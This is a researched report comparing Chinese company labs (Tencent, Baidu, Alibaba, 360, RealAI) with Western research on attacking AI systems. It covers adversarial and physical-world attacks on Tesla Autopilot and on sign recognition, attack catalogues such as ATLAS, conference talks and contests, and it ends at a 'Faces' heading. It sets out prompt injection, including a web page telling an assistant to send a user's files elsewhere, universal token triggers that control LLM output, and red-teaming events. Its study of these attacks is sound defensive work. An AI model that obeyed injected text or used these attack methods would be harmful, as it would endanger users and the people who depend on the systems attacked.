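# Chinese company labs and Western research on attacks against AI systems

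## The labs and the attacks they study

Machine-learning systems recognise faces, help steer cars, screen uploaded images and, increasingly, operate other software on a user's behalf. Attackers can exploit ordinary software bugs in these systems or weaknesses found only in trained models. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning or, more broadly, AI security. In China, Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba, 360 and Huawei all have staff working on it, as does RealAI, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Western research comes from universities and from teams at Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

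People often make four claims about the Chinese labs: they were prominent at the hacker conferences Black Hat and DEF CON and then withdrew, they favour attacks with physical objects, they disclose flaws under different rules, and they are closer to standards bodies. To test any of these claims, we need to define what counts as an attack on AI and tell the labs apart.

### How the attacks work

The classic attack is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. A linear classifier for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels shows why a slight change can be enough. It multiplies each of the 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is above zero. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and a photograph scores 1.5, an attacker can lower the score by shifting every pixel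 by 0.02, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.02 is about five of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, which few people would notice.

If the direction of each shift were random, most of the shifts would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much. Deep neural networks aren't linear, but they are often close enough to it over small changes that the attacker can use the gradient (how fast the score changes with each input) in place of the weights.

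Computing a gradient directly requires the model's internal parameters, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack works without them, most straightforwardly by sending the model many inputs and observing the outputs. Hao (2020), in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, cited an earlier attack by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that succeeded 95.5% of the time but needed 104,342 queries on average, enough traffic for a company to notice or limit. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *AISecMatrix*, Tencent's catalogue of attacks on AI, put the number at thousands of queries for a face-comparison model and warned that real systems would be in serious danger if it fell below 100.

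A transfer attack is a black-box attack that someone prepares on one model and uses on another. It works because models with similar jobs tend to make similar mistakes, and it may need hardly any queries to the target. Readers can therefore learn little about how hard an attack was from the label "black-box" alone.

A physical-world attack uses real objects, such as stickers or printed glasses, in front of a camera or other sensor. The attacker can't edit the pixels directly. According to *AISecMatrix*, the usual approach is to compute a pattern on a substitute model and then print it. Much is lost in the process, because printers distort colours, and light, angle and distance keep changing. Researchers compensate by restricting the pattern to printable colours and optimising it over many simulated views. Even so, success on a digital file is weak evidence that an attack will work on a road.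 Presentation attack is a looser category that covers fooling a face or fingerprint check with a fake or a prop, whether or not it was designed by computation.

Prompt injection is hidden or hostile text that a language model reads as an instruction. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling the assistant to send the user's files elsewhere. The model receives its instructions and the content it is meant to read as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates them. Tencent Zhuque Lab tested DeepSeek Harness, a program for running AI agents, against such attacks in 14,560 runs and reported high success rates for some of them, including instructions written in invisible Unicode characters.

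AI infrastructure flaws are ordinary bugs in the programs that train, serve or connect models. *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform* (Dou, 2017) describes an early case from 2017, in which Tencent's Blade team found a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's free platform for building AI applications. Some common model file formats also let an attacker hide code that runs when a user loads the file. A vendor can usually patch flaws like these. By contrast, Baidu's engineers conceded in 2019 that the industry had no comprehensive solution for adversarial examples, and it still has none.

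### Who the labs are

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, has several easily confused security labs. One of them, Tencent Keen Security Lab, was formed in January 2016 from an existing research group called Keen Team. It works on operating systems, phones, cloud services and connected devices. Tencent Keen Security Lab (2020) described cars as a major focus, with projects going back to 2015. The lab also tricked Tesla's Autopilot, as Pandaily reported in *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked*. Much of Keen's output, though, is about breaking into devices that may or may not contain AI.

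Tencent Xuanwu Lab does broad security research. Its older posts analyze flaws in WinRAR, Adobe Reader and macOS. More recent ones include a white paper on the risks of running web browsers inside AI services and a study of "ghost dependencies", the lab's name for a supply-chain risk that arises when AI coding agents make decisions about software for the user.

Zhuque Lab is Tencent's lab devoted to AI. By its own account, it began in 2019 under the company's Security Platform Department and now covers language models, agents and the detection of AI-generated content. It publishes A.I.G, an open-source tool for testing AI systems, and says it has helped vendors including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft fix flaws.

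X-Lab, a team within Baidu Security, was active in the field by 2020, when Hao presented its transfer attacks on cloud image services. Its main tool is AdvBox, which generates adversarial examples and measures how well models resist them. Baidu's entry in the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, a survey from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, presents AdvBox as a defensive product as well, with functions for hardening models and detecting hostile inputs.

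Alibaba used adversarial examples on its shopping sites before it had a dedicated lab. From the end of 2018, verification codes on Taobao and Tmall carried small distortions that people could read through but automated code-breakers could not, according to TC260. Alibaba's Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory (AAIG) followed in July 2021 with 120 researchers, according to Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* (2021). The lab covers fairness and interpretability as well as attacks. Its public code includes a library for making image models more robust and a black-box attack that its researchers published in 2022.

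360, the Chinese antivirus and internet-security company, runs an AI Security Research Institute that tends to study infrastructure. 360 says the institute has found more than 70 flaws in basic AI software and hardware, including the frameworks TensorFlow and Caffe and widely used graphics processors.

Huawei fits the group least well. Its entry in the same white paper is about keeping fingerprint and face data in an isolated part of a phone's chip, which is defensive and has little to do with fooling a model.

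RealAI is a separate company that started in July 2018 with support from Tsinghua's AI institute, according to Notrice (2024), in *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing*. Its researchers have unlocked phones with printed glasses. It sells RealSafe, a platform for testing models that China Daily likened to antivirus software. In 2019, TC260 attributed a RealSafe platform to Tsinghua itself and described it as a free open-source library, so it is hard to separate the university's work from the company's.

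Western research is more scattered. By 2020, Microsoft had an Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team that regularly assessed the company's critical systems. IBM released the Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolbox, a close counterpart of AdvBox, and its researchers developed scores for comparing how well networks resist attack. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic test the models they build, and Nvidia makes much of the hardware and software that AI models run on. University groups do much of the remaining research.

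The two sides also overlap. Some papers have authors from both, and some researchers have ties to both, so any count by country has to decide how to classify them. In *Reverse Engineering AI Models*, Li's slides list both 360 and a professorship at the University of Georgia. IBM's Chinese subsidiary co-wrote the TC260 white paper with Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "security" and "safety". In English, people who work on AI usually use "security" for protecting a system from attackers and "safety" for protecting people from harm the system might do, by accident or through misuse. The translator of TC260's white paper noted the ambiguity and chose "security" wherever the meaning was debatable.

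That white paper uses the heading AI *anquan* for Baidu's tools against adversarial examples, 360's monitoring system for connected cars, and an IBM toolkit that detects bias in models. Few English speakers would call the IBM toolkit a security tool. Chinese researchers do distinguish security from safety when they need to. Hao's English slides use "security-related" for distortions that an attacker computes, and "safety-related" for blur, weather and changes of light, which need no attacker. But a lab or standard with AI *anquan* in its name may concern either subject, so a count based on names will include work that has nothing to do with attacks.

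In English, "AI security" can also mean using AI to do security work, and Tencent's labs now do plenty of this. In August 2025, Tencent Xuanwu Lab's automated bug-finder, Atuin, found a serious flaw in gnark, a cryptography library. The lab has since run Atuin on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, and it solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%. Atuin used GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which had reported 68.7% for the same model with different surrounding software. Tencent Zhuque Lab has a similar system, Corvus AI, which found a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a local user gain extra privileges. 360 says its own system has found close to 1,000 flaws, a figure TechBullion repeated in a promotional article. This work is impressive, but using AI to find flaws in other software is not an attack on AI.

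### Two maps from 2020

In 2020 each side published a catalogue of the attacks it took seriously. Both catalogues use the format of ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains as a reference on how intruders behave in computer networks. ATT&CK is a table whose columns are tactics, the things an intruder needs to get done, such as gaining entry or stealing data. Each column lists techniques for carrying out its tactic.

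Tencent's AI Security Attack Matrix, which Zhuque wrote with the company's research arm, Tencent AI Lab, follows the life of an AI system from the software and hardware it depends on, through data collection, training, deployment and everyday use, to the consequences of an attack. It covers poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, stolen models, and digital and physical adversarial examples. It also covers some low-level attacks, citing a result in which flipping 13 of a model's 93 million bits cut its accuracy at classifying images from 70% to 0.1%. The authors drew on thousands of papers as well as real incidents, according to Tencent Tech's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix?*, and for several entries they acknowledged that research was at an early stage and no mature defence existed.

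The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix is closer to a handbook for security analysts on duty, whereas Tencent's map is closer to a survey of what research has shown to be possible. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the matrix that October as a joint project with MITRE, with contributions from IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and others, and input from researchers at Toronto, Cardiff and Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft wrote for the analysts who would have to deal with an attack because it had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It seeded the matrix with attacks that it and MITRE had vetted against systems in actual use, and it stressed that real attackers combine techniques for fooling models with older methods such as phishing.

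Each map's grades for its attacks reflect this. Tencent Tech described three levels from the start: well established, under research, and potential threat. MITRE added grades only in 2025 and based them on evidence of use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it.

The larger difference is in upkeep. MITRE renamed the joint matrix ATLAS, which had 30 techniques and 13 case studies when its website opened in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, with a batch of new entries on AI agents. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, more recently counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE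 ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases. The 16 companies they thank for their help include Microsoft, JPMorganChase, Siemens and Fujitsu, but no Chinese companies.

Tencent's matrix has no comparable record of growth. The latest dated incident in *AISecMatrix* is from June 2020, and the matrix has no entry for prompt injection. Tencent Zhuque Lab still lists the matrix among its products, but its newer work is on software, above all A.I.G, and on tests such as SkillTrustBench, a benchmark for the safety of add-on "skills" for AI agents. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released SkillTrustBench together with the lab.

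## Paper counts, conference talks and public contests

Paper counts give a first idea of how much research each side does, which neither catalogue shows. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends, counted English-language papers on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 8,984 of them (27% of the world total) and authors at American organisations to 6,064 (18%). The American papers were cited more, with an average of 43.3 citations each, compared with 25.9 for the Chinese papers.

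Part of that gap probably comes from the papers' ages. China's output grew by 105% over the period while America's shrank by 9%, so the average Chinese paper is newer and has had less time to collect citations. A second table largely avoids this problem. It counts 1,084 Chinese papers (32%) and 854 American ones (26%), and its totals fit a setting, described in ETO's *Documentation*, that limits the data to the most-cited 10% of each year's papers. About 12% of all the Chinese papers are in that group, against 14% of the American ones, a much smaller difference than the averages suggest. America still has a clear lead within the group, where its papers average 226.4 citations and China's 129.2, though age affects those figures too.

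Company labs write only a small part of this. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most papers of any organisation, 545, and Tsinghua University is second with 384. No company is in the top ten, and neither is any American university. The companies with the most papers include these:

| Company | Home country | Papers, 2019–2024 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | 140 | 83.5 |
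| Tencent | China | 128 | 71.1 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 | 59.4 |
| IBM | United States | 120 | 70.8 |
| Baidu | China | 52 | 78.5 |
| Amazon | United States | 50 | 47.8 |
| Huawei | China | 44 | 36.0 |
| Nvidia | United States | 32 | 238.9 |

Tencent and Alibaba are roughly level with Microsoft and IBM. Nvidia's average is very high, but it has only 32 papers, so one or two famous ones could account for most of it. Tencent's papers have more citations in total, about 9,100 to Nvidia's 7,600. The four Chinese companies together contributed to at most 349 papers, less than 4% of the Chinese total, so the national figures mostly reflect research at universities.

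ETO stresses that these numbers are estimates. It assigns topics with statistical models and counts a joint paper once for each country involved. It leaves out most work published in Chinese because Chinese policies have made the data hard to get, so China's real total is probably higher. It also counts only research articles, which excludes conference talks, company white papers and tools such as Tencent's attack matrix.

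The company figures also don't show which team wrote a paper. Many of Tencent's 128 papers could come from AI researchers with no connection to its security labs, and Microsoft's 140 may include work from its laboratory in Beijing. *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024) definitely came from a security lab, as all three researchers were at Tencent Xuanwu Lab. The lab presented the work at Black Hat the following summer. For teams like this, conference programmes are often a better record than journals.

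### Talks at Black Hat and DEF CON

Black Hat is a professional security conference held in Las Vegas every August, with smaller editions in Europe and Asia. Its main talks are called briefings, and a separate programme, Arsenal, is for tool demonstrations. DEF CON, a larger and less formal hacker convention, takes place in Las Vegas the same week.

Tencent's Keen lab was well known at Black Hat for breaking into cars. In 2017 its researchers presented a remote attack on a Tesla, and in 2018 another that reached the car's Autopilot computer. Both attacks exploited ordinary software flaws rather than fooling a trained model, so they are poor evidence of an early Chinese lead in attacking AI.

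Baidu's X-Lab gave more of the talks about attacking AI. *Magic Tricks for Self-driving Cars* (Xu, 2018), presented at DEF CON in August 2018, showed how to fool YOLOv3, a popular model for detecting objects in images. Xu did the work as an X-Lab intern and called it a proof of concept that didn't target any particular carmaker. On 6 December, the lab presented a physical-world attack on object detection at Black Hat Europe. The team altered the target object, not the camera's data, according to the abstract in InfoconDB's *Perception Deception* (2018). The talk came from a Chinese company, but Black Hat's *Tao Wei* lists that speaker under Baidu USA, so calling it Chinese research is a judgement call.

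X-Lab continued this for two more years. In 2019 it gave a related talk in Singapore, for which Xiong, Wei and colleagues prepared the slides, *Hacking Object Detectors Is Just Like Training Neural Networks*. It presented its work on transfer attacks against cloud image services at DEF CON China in May 2019 (InfoconDB, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service*, 2019), and Hao spoke on the subject again at Black Hat Asia on 2 October 2020. The lab had given another talk there the day before, on tracing the sources of fake news. InfoconDB's *Dou Goodman* lists the head of the lab's AI security team on both Black Hat Asia talks, but only Hao's was about attacking AI.

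Tencent's Face ID talk is harder to classify. On 7 August 2019, Xuanwu Lab explained at Black Hat USA how to get past liveness detection, the step in a face or voice check that should distinguish a live person from a recording. The slides, *Biometric Authentication Under Threat* (Chen, Ma and Ma, 2019), cover two approaches. One feeds false video or audio into the device's hardware, which is closer to ordinary hacking because it bypasses the camera. The other is a presentation attack that exploits situations in which the check is weak.

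#### DEF CON China

Baidu also brought DEF CON to Beijing, organising the first edition, held from 11 to 13 May 2018 (Zhang, 2018, *DEFCON China 2018*). DEF CON (2019) gave the dates of the second edition, named DEF CON China 1.0, as 31 May to 2 June 2019. According to Pandaily's *DEF CON and Baidu Security Nurturing China’s Hacker Community*, DEF CON's founder, Jeff Moss, hoped to build a hacker community in China over the next four or five years. DEF CON planned a third edition for spring 2020 but put it on hold because of Covid-19.

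Most of the talks in Beijing were not about attacking AI. An undated list on sec.today that appears to match the 2018 event has 21 entries, and only two are clearly about fooling a model. Kang Li, the researcher with ties to both 360 and the University of Georgia, spoke about attacks that exploit the resizing of images, and the other talk was about image search engines. Keen and Xuanwu both spoke about Windows, and Baidu spoke about memory-safe programming languages.

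DEF CON China also had an AI Village, a side programme on machine learning. In its main attack talk, Raphael Norwitz, a recent Columbia graduate, showed how malware could change a neural network's behaviour by overwriting its weights in a computer's live memory. AI Village lists several other speakers from American universities and from the Silicon Valley office of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, but none of Baidu's own researchers.

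Few conference talks at the time were about attacking AI. Judging by their titles, only four of the 94 entries in InfoconDB's *Black Hat USA 2020* (2020) were about attacking or defending machine-learning models. Of the 40 entries in InfoconDB's *Black Hat Asia 2020* (2020), only Hao's was on this subject. With so few talks overall, two or three from Baidu stand out, but having none the next year would mean little.

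#### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

AI now takes up far more of the programme. Straiker's *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells AI security products, counts 35 of 121 briefings as relevant to AI security. The count includes talks on using AI to attack ordinary software, so the share about attacks on AI itself is lower.

Tencent's Xuanwu Lab presented work by Liang and colleagues at Black Hat USA in August 2025. They look for a short string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, that makes the model produce exactly the output an attacker wants. Finding the string takes white-box access, but the string then works in many different prompts, and the attacker doesn't have to know the surrounding text. The string is an adversarial example used for prompt injection. Conference Intel's *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers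 for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (2025), a machine-written summary of the talk, gives a success rate of roughly 70% on open models, including Qwen and Llama, and describes a demonstration in which the researchers ran their own code through AI coding agents.

A second Tencent talk that day was about using AI as a tool. According to Conference Intel's *More Flows, More Bugs* (2025), another Tencent lab used language models to improve CodeQL, a program that searches source code for bugs, and detected 15% more data flows across more than 5,000 projects. Xuanwu's talk in August 2026 was also about using AI as a tool. Straiker describes it as using language models to find more than 100 flaws in Chrome and Android.

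Chinese companies have also presented tools for testing AI at Black Hat conferences. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard)* links to the Black Hat Europe 2025 Arsenal schedule, which listed the tool. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, showed Agent Miner at Black Hat Asia in April 2026. ByteDance SE Lab's *Volcano Engine Unveils Agent Miner and BoardSentinel at Black Hat Asia 2026* (2026) describes Agent Miner as a group of AI agents that audits other agents. It scans their code for possible weaknesses, then writes and runs an attack to confirm each one. A place in Arsenal shows that the organisers found a tool worth demonstrating, but it is weaker evidence of original research than a briefing.

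### Did the Chinese labs withdraw?

The claim of withdrawal is well supported in one case, the contest Pwn2Own. Entrants break into fully updated phones, browsers and operating systems for cash, using flaws that the makers don't yet know about. In *From Vegas to Chengdu*, an ETH Zurich study, Benincasa (2024) traced Chinese teams' share of the prize money. It rose from 13% in 2014 to 42% in 2015, 68% in 2016 and 79% in 2017, when they won $665,000 of $833,000 and took the top five places. Most of the winners worked for Tencent or 360.

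In September 2017, Zhou Hongyi, the head of 360, argued publicly that Chinese hackers who competed abroad should stay in China, along with their knowledge. Late that year, the government told Chaitin, a Beijing security company that had just competed, to give up international hacking contests. In 2018 it barred Chinese teams from exploit contests abroad, and that November the Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu as a domestic replacement. Nobody at Pwn2Own tried to hack an iPhone or a Google Pixel in 2022 or 2023, which Benincasa attributes to the absence of Chinese specialists, not to better phone security.

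But this restriction was narrow, and Chinese teams still reached the finals of DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest every year through 2023. Contestants there solve problems the organisers built for the contest, so they don't reveal undisclosed flaws in real products.

Chinese researchers also kept speaking at foreign conferences. Guang Gong, one of 360's best-known researchers, presented at Black Hat USA 2020, two years after the ban. Qidan He, a former Pwn2Own champion now at JD.com, was on the 2025 programme of CanSecWest, the Canadian conference where Pwn2Own began, with *BadResolve*, a talk describing new Android flaws. Even ordinary hacking research of the kind Pwn2Own rewards was therefore still reaching foreign audiences.

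The evidence is thinnest for 2021 to 2024. No one seems to have published a count of talks by company and subject, and Chinese labs may well have given fewer talks in those years. If they did, the contest ban would be only one of several possible reasons.

Travel problems can keep Chinese researchers from speaking at conferences abroad. Three Tencent researchers prepared the Face ID talk, but only one gave it because the others couldn't get US visas, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers spoof FaceID biometric liveness detection with video injection and tape*. Black Hat USA and Black Hat Asia were both online in 2020, which removed the problem for a while. When in-person conferences resumed, China still required long quarantines for returning travellers, and did so until January 2023.

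American sanctions are another possible reason, though they don't seem to have stopped people from speaking at conferences. The US government put 360 on its export blacklist in May 2020, and Gong spoke that August. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Tencent gave two briefings in Las Vegas that summer. Sanctions may have had more effect on bug reports. Benincasa found that 360 and Tencent sent far fewer to Google, Microsoft and Apple from 2021 onward, and thought that sanctions and job changes were the likely causes. A single departure could be enough to cause a drop. When Han Zinuo left 360 for the phone maker OPPO in 2020, 360's reports to Google fell sharply and OPPO's rose. Baidu's talks on attacking AI may be just as vulnerable to departures, because the same few names recur in them.

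Companies also withdraw talks themselves. AppleInsider's *Face ID attention detection security defeated with glasses and tape* mentions a researcher at Ant Financial, Alibaba's payments affiliate, who was due to present an easy way to bypass Face ID at Black Hat. The talk was cancelled after Ant asked the researcher to withdraw it, saying the work was incomplete and would mislead people.

The biggest change in China's hacking contests is that organisers now publish less about the results. Cary and Benincasa collected data on more than 120 contests held in the country since 2004. Benincasa told Insurance Journal (2025) that many now include Chinese electric cars, phones and computers among the targets. Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, which Chinese labs can't enter if the ban still holds.

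### Three public contests

Contests on attacking AI models have been more open. In August 2018 GeekPwn, a contest series that Keen Team had founded in Beijing, held the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) at DEF CON. According to Alibaba Cloud (2018), six teams from China and abroad each defended an image classifier while attacking the other teams' classifiers. An attacker had to make a rival's classifier give a particular wrong answer, which is harder than causing just any error. The teams knew nothing about one another's models and couldn't send them test queries, so they had to rely entirely on attacks that transferred from other models.

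TSAIL, a machine-learning group at Tsinghua, won the six-team contest in Las Vegas. It computed changes to an image that fooled several well-known networks at once, because a change that works on all of them has a good chance of working on an unfamiliar one. It also used momentum, meaning that each step of the computation follows a running average of the gradients so far, which makes the change less likely to depend on a quirk of one network. The contest was small, but the group had also won all three tracks of a Google-hosted competition in 2017, against more than 100 teams. TSAIL competed in Las Vegas months after the ban on foreign exploit contests, which suggests that the ban didn't cover attacks on models built for a competition.

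The generative AI red-teaming event at DEF CON in August 2023 required no such expertise. Visitors had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make language models misbehave, for instance by revealing a hidden credit card number or inventing facts about a politician. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, supplied the models, and none was Chinese. About 2,200 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. The event was good at showing what the public can do with words alone, but participants had only a chat window, so they could not attempt gradient attacks like those at CAAD.

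China's 2025 crowd test was closer to a bug hunt. Testers examined Chinese language-model products and found 281 flaws, 177 of them (63%) specific to such models. The other 104 were therefore kinds that also occur in ordinary software, which is consistent with the attention Zhuque and 360 give to infrastructure.

The 281 flaws and the 17,000 conversations are not comparable, because hundreds of DEF CON visitors could each score points for finding the same weakness, whereas a bug hunt normally counts a flaw once. Of the three contests, only CAAD had Chinese and foreign teams attempt the same task under the same rules. All three took place entirely on computers, so none of them is evidence that Chinese researchers favour physical-world attacks.

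## Experiments on cars, faces and AI services

Two Chinese demonstrations do fit that claim. Keen put stickers on the road in front of a Tesla, and RealAI used printed glasses. But Western researchers had been attacking face recognition with printed patterns since 2016 and road-sign recognition since 2017.

### Why real objects are harder

Besides changing views and inaccurate printing, a physical attacker faces two other problems, which Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The attacker can alter a stop sign but not the background behind it, and cameras miss very faint changes.

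Printing errors can also be much larger than the changes an attack makes to an image. When a team led from Carnegie Mellon University digitally altered photographs of faces, an average change of 1.7 brightness levels per pixel was enough to defeat face recognition. Printing a pattern and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. Problems like these led some researchers to conclude that physical attacks weren't a realistic threat, according to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019).

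Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a way around much of this. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here *x* is the object's original colouring, *x′* is the attacker's version, and *y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. *T* is the range of possible views, and *t* is a random view from it, with its own angle, distance, lighting and printing error. The first term is the average log probability, over those views, that the model answers *y*. The second is the average visible difference between the two versions, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Raising λ makes the pattern less conspicuous but usually less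 reliable.

The logarithm heavily penalises patterns that fail from some angles. Suppose one pattern has a 99% chance of working from straight ahead but only a 1% chance from each of three other angles, while another has a 60% chance from all four. The first has an average logarithm of about −3.5 and the second about −0.5, so the second ranks higher.

A computer can't try every view, so at each step it samples a few dozen and uses the gradient to find a small change that helps across all of them. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle this way, and a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The classifier labelled a baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. These were white-box attacks. A wider range of views required a more visible change.

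### Cars

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three experiments on a Model S running software from 2018. The first was on the automatic wipers, which used a camera and a neural network that scored how likely the windscreen was to be wet, from 0 to 1. Keen's researchers had already taken control of the Autopilot computer in their own test car, so they could feed it altered images and read the scores. But they treated the network as a black box because they couldn't fully decode the software that ran it.

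The team had no gradients to work with, so it started with 50 random patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best found so far, a method called particle swarm optimisation. This raised one image's score from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started working very fast. Nobody can change every pixel that a real camera sees, so the team put a screen in front of the car and optimised the picture on it using the car's own responses, which also set off the wipers.

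In the second experiment, Keen first tried to hide a real lane line. This worked only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the researchers concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust. They had more success creating a false lane. When they added three tiny squares to a camera image, the software detected a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the ground at a real intersection, and the car, steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane. Keen didn't publish a success rate for either physical test.

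The third experiment used ordinary hacking. The researchers exploited software flaws to take over the Autopilot computer remotely, then steered the car with a wireless gamepad. They could steer without restriction when the car was parked or in cruise control at high speed, but only at about 8 km/h when it had just shifted from reverse into drive. Unlike the wiper and lane attacks, this attack requires control of the victim's Autopilot computer.

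Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said drivers wouldn't encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen. It said the lane attack wasn't a real-world concern because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. Before Keen reported this research, Tesla had fixed the main flaw behind the steering hack in 2017 and released another security update in 2018. Tesla didn't dispute that the lane attack works, and its argument depends entirely on the driver paying attention.

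Keen returned to lane detection in *Too Good to Be Safe*, a paper for the 2021 USENIX Security conference written with researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Penn State. Jing, Tang and colleagues searched systematically for markings, scoring each candidate on how visible it was to a person and how strong a lane the software reported. They compared five search methods. The best markings were long strips, some only a centimetre wide. In a test at a crossroads, with nobody intervening, the car ended up 5.1 metres off course in the oncoming lane, at an average speed above 40 km/h.

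The team blamed oversensitivity, which fits Keen's earlier finding that real lane lines were hard to hide. The result is alarming, but it comes from one car running the same 2018 software. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix. At the same conference, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reported a 100% collision rate for another attack on automated lane centring, even with automatic emergency braking.

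Designers of many self-driving systems combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance using lasers, hoping that one sensor will compensate for the other's errors. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both at once by changing an object's shape, such as by making a traffic cone look slightly worn. Their white-box attack hid more than 90% of objects inserted digitally into recorded driving scenes. Lidar on a real vehicle missed a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up both sensors missed it at 85–90% of the 20 positions tested. Collisions occurred only in a simulator, where a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none.

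Baidu Research is among the affiliations on that paper, so Baidu helped attack its own system. But the four lead authors worked at American institutions, so calling the paper a Baidu experiment would overstate the company's role.

The American stop-sign study also had high success rates, but against much easier targets. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves and had full access to. One classifier labeled a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every stationary test and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from an approaching car. However, the researchers cropped each image around the sign by hand, and a car's software has to do this itself. When they made the cropping partly random, the average rate of the speed-limit error fell to 70%.

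McAfee, an American antivirus company, came closer to what Keen had done. In 2020 it published tests on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. Its researchers had designed stickers to fool their own classifier, and the stickers also worked on the cars. The researchers then removed the stickers one by one and found that a single short piece of black tape could make a car read a 35 mph sign as 85. With one version of cruise control, the car began speeding up towards 85 before the tester braked.

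Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said newer versions handled such signs, and a 2020 car resisted the attack in McAfee's very limited test. McAfee described the work as highly academic.

#### How well do sign attacks work on newer cars?

The best evidence comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from brands that sell well in the United States. They recreated three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and prepared each on two substitute AI models. Some of the cars read only stop signs or only speed limits, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, and they tested each combination in three drives.

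In 28 of the 30 cases, the attack never worked. It worked every time in the other two, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred the attacks between models.

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory. If the team showed one of these cars a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, the car still acted as though the sign were there until it had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, it hides the sign throughout only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false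 detection is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack works 65% of the time.

Memory can't fully explain the results, however, because the car that the two attacks fooled had it, and the one car without it resisted every attack. The tests also took place in sunshine at 5 mph and included no Chinese brands, so they are weak evidence about cars sold in China. But they are a good reason not to assume that an attack with a high success rate on a research model will work as well on a car on sale.

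### Faces

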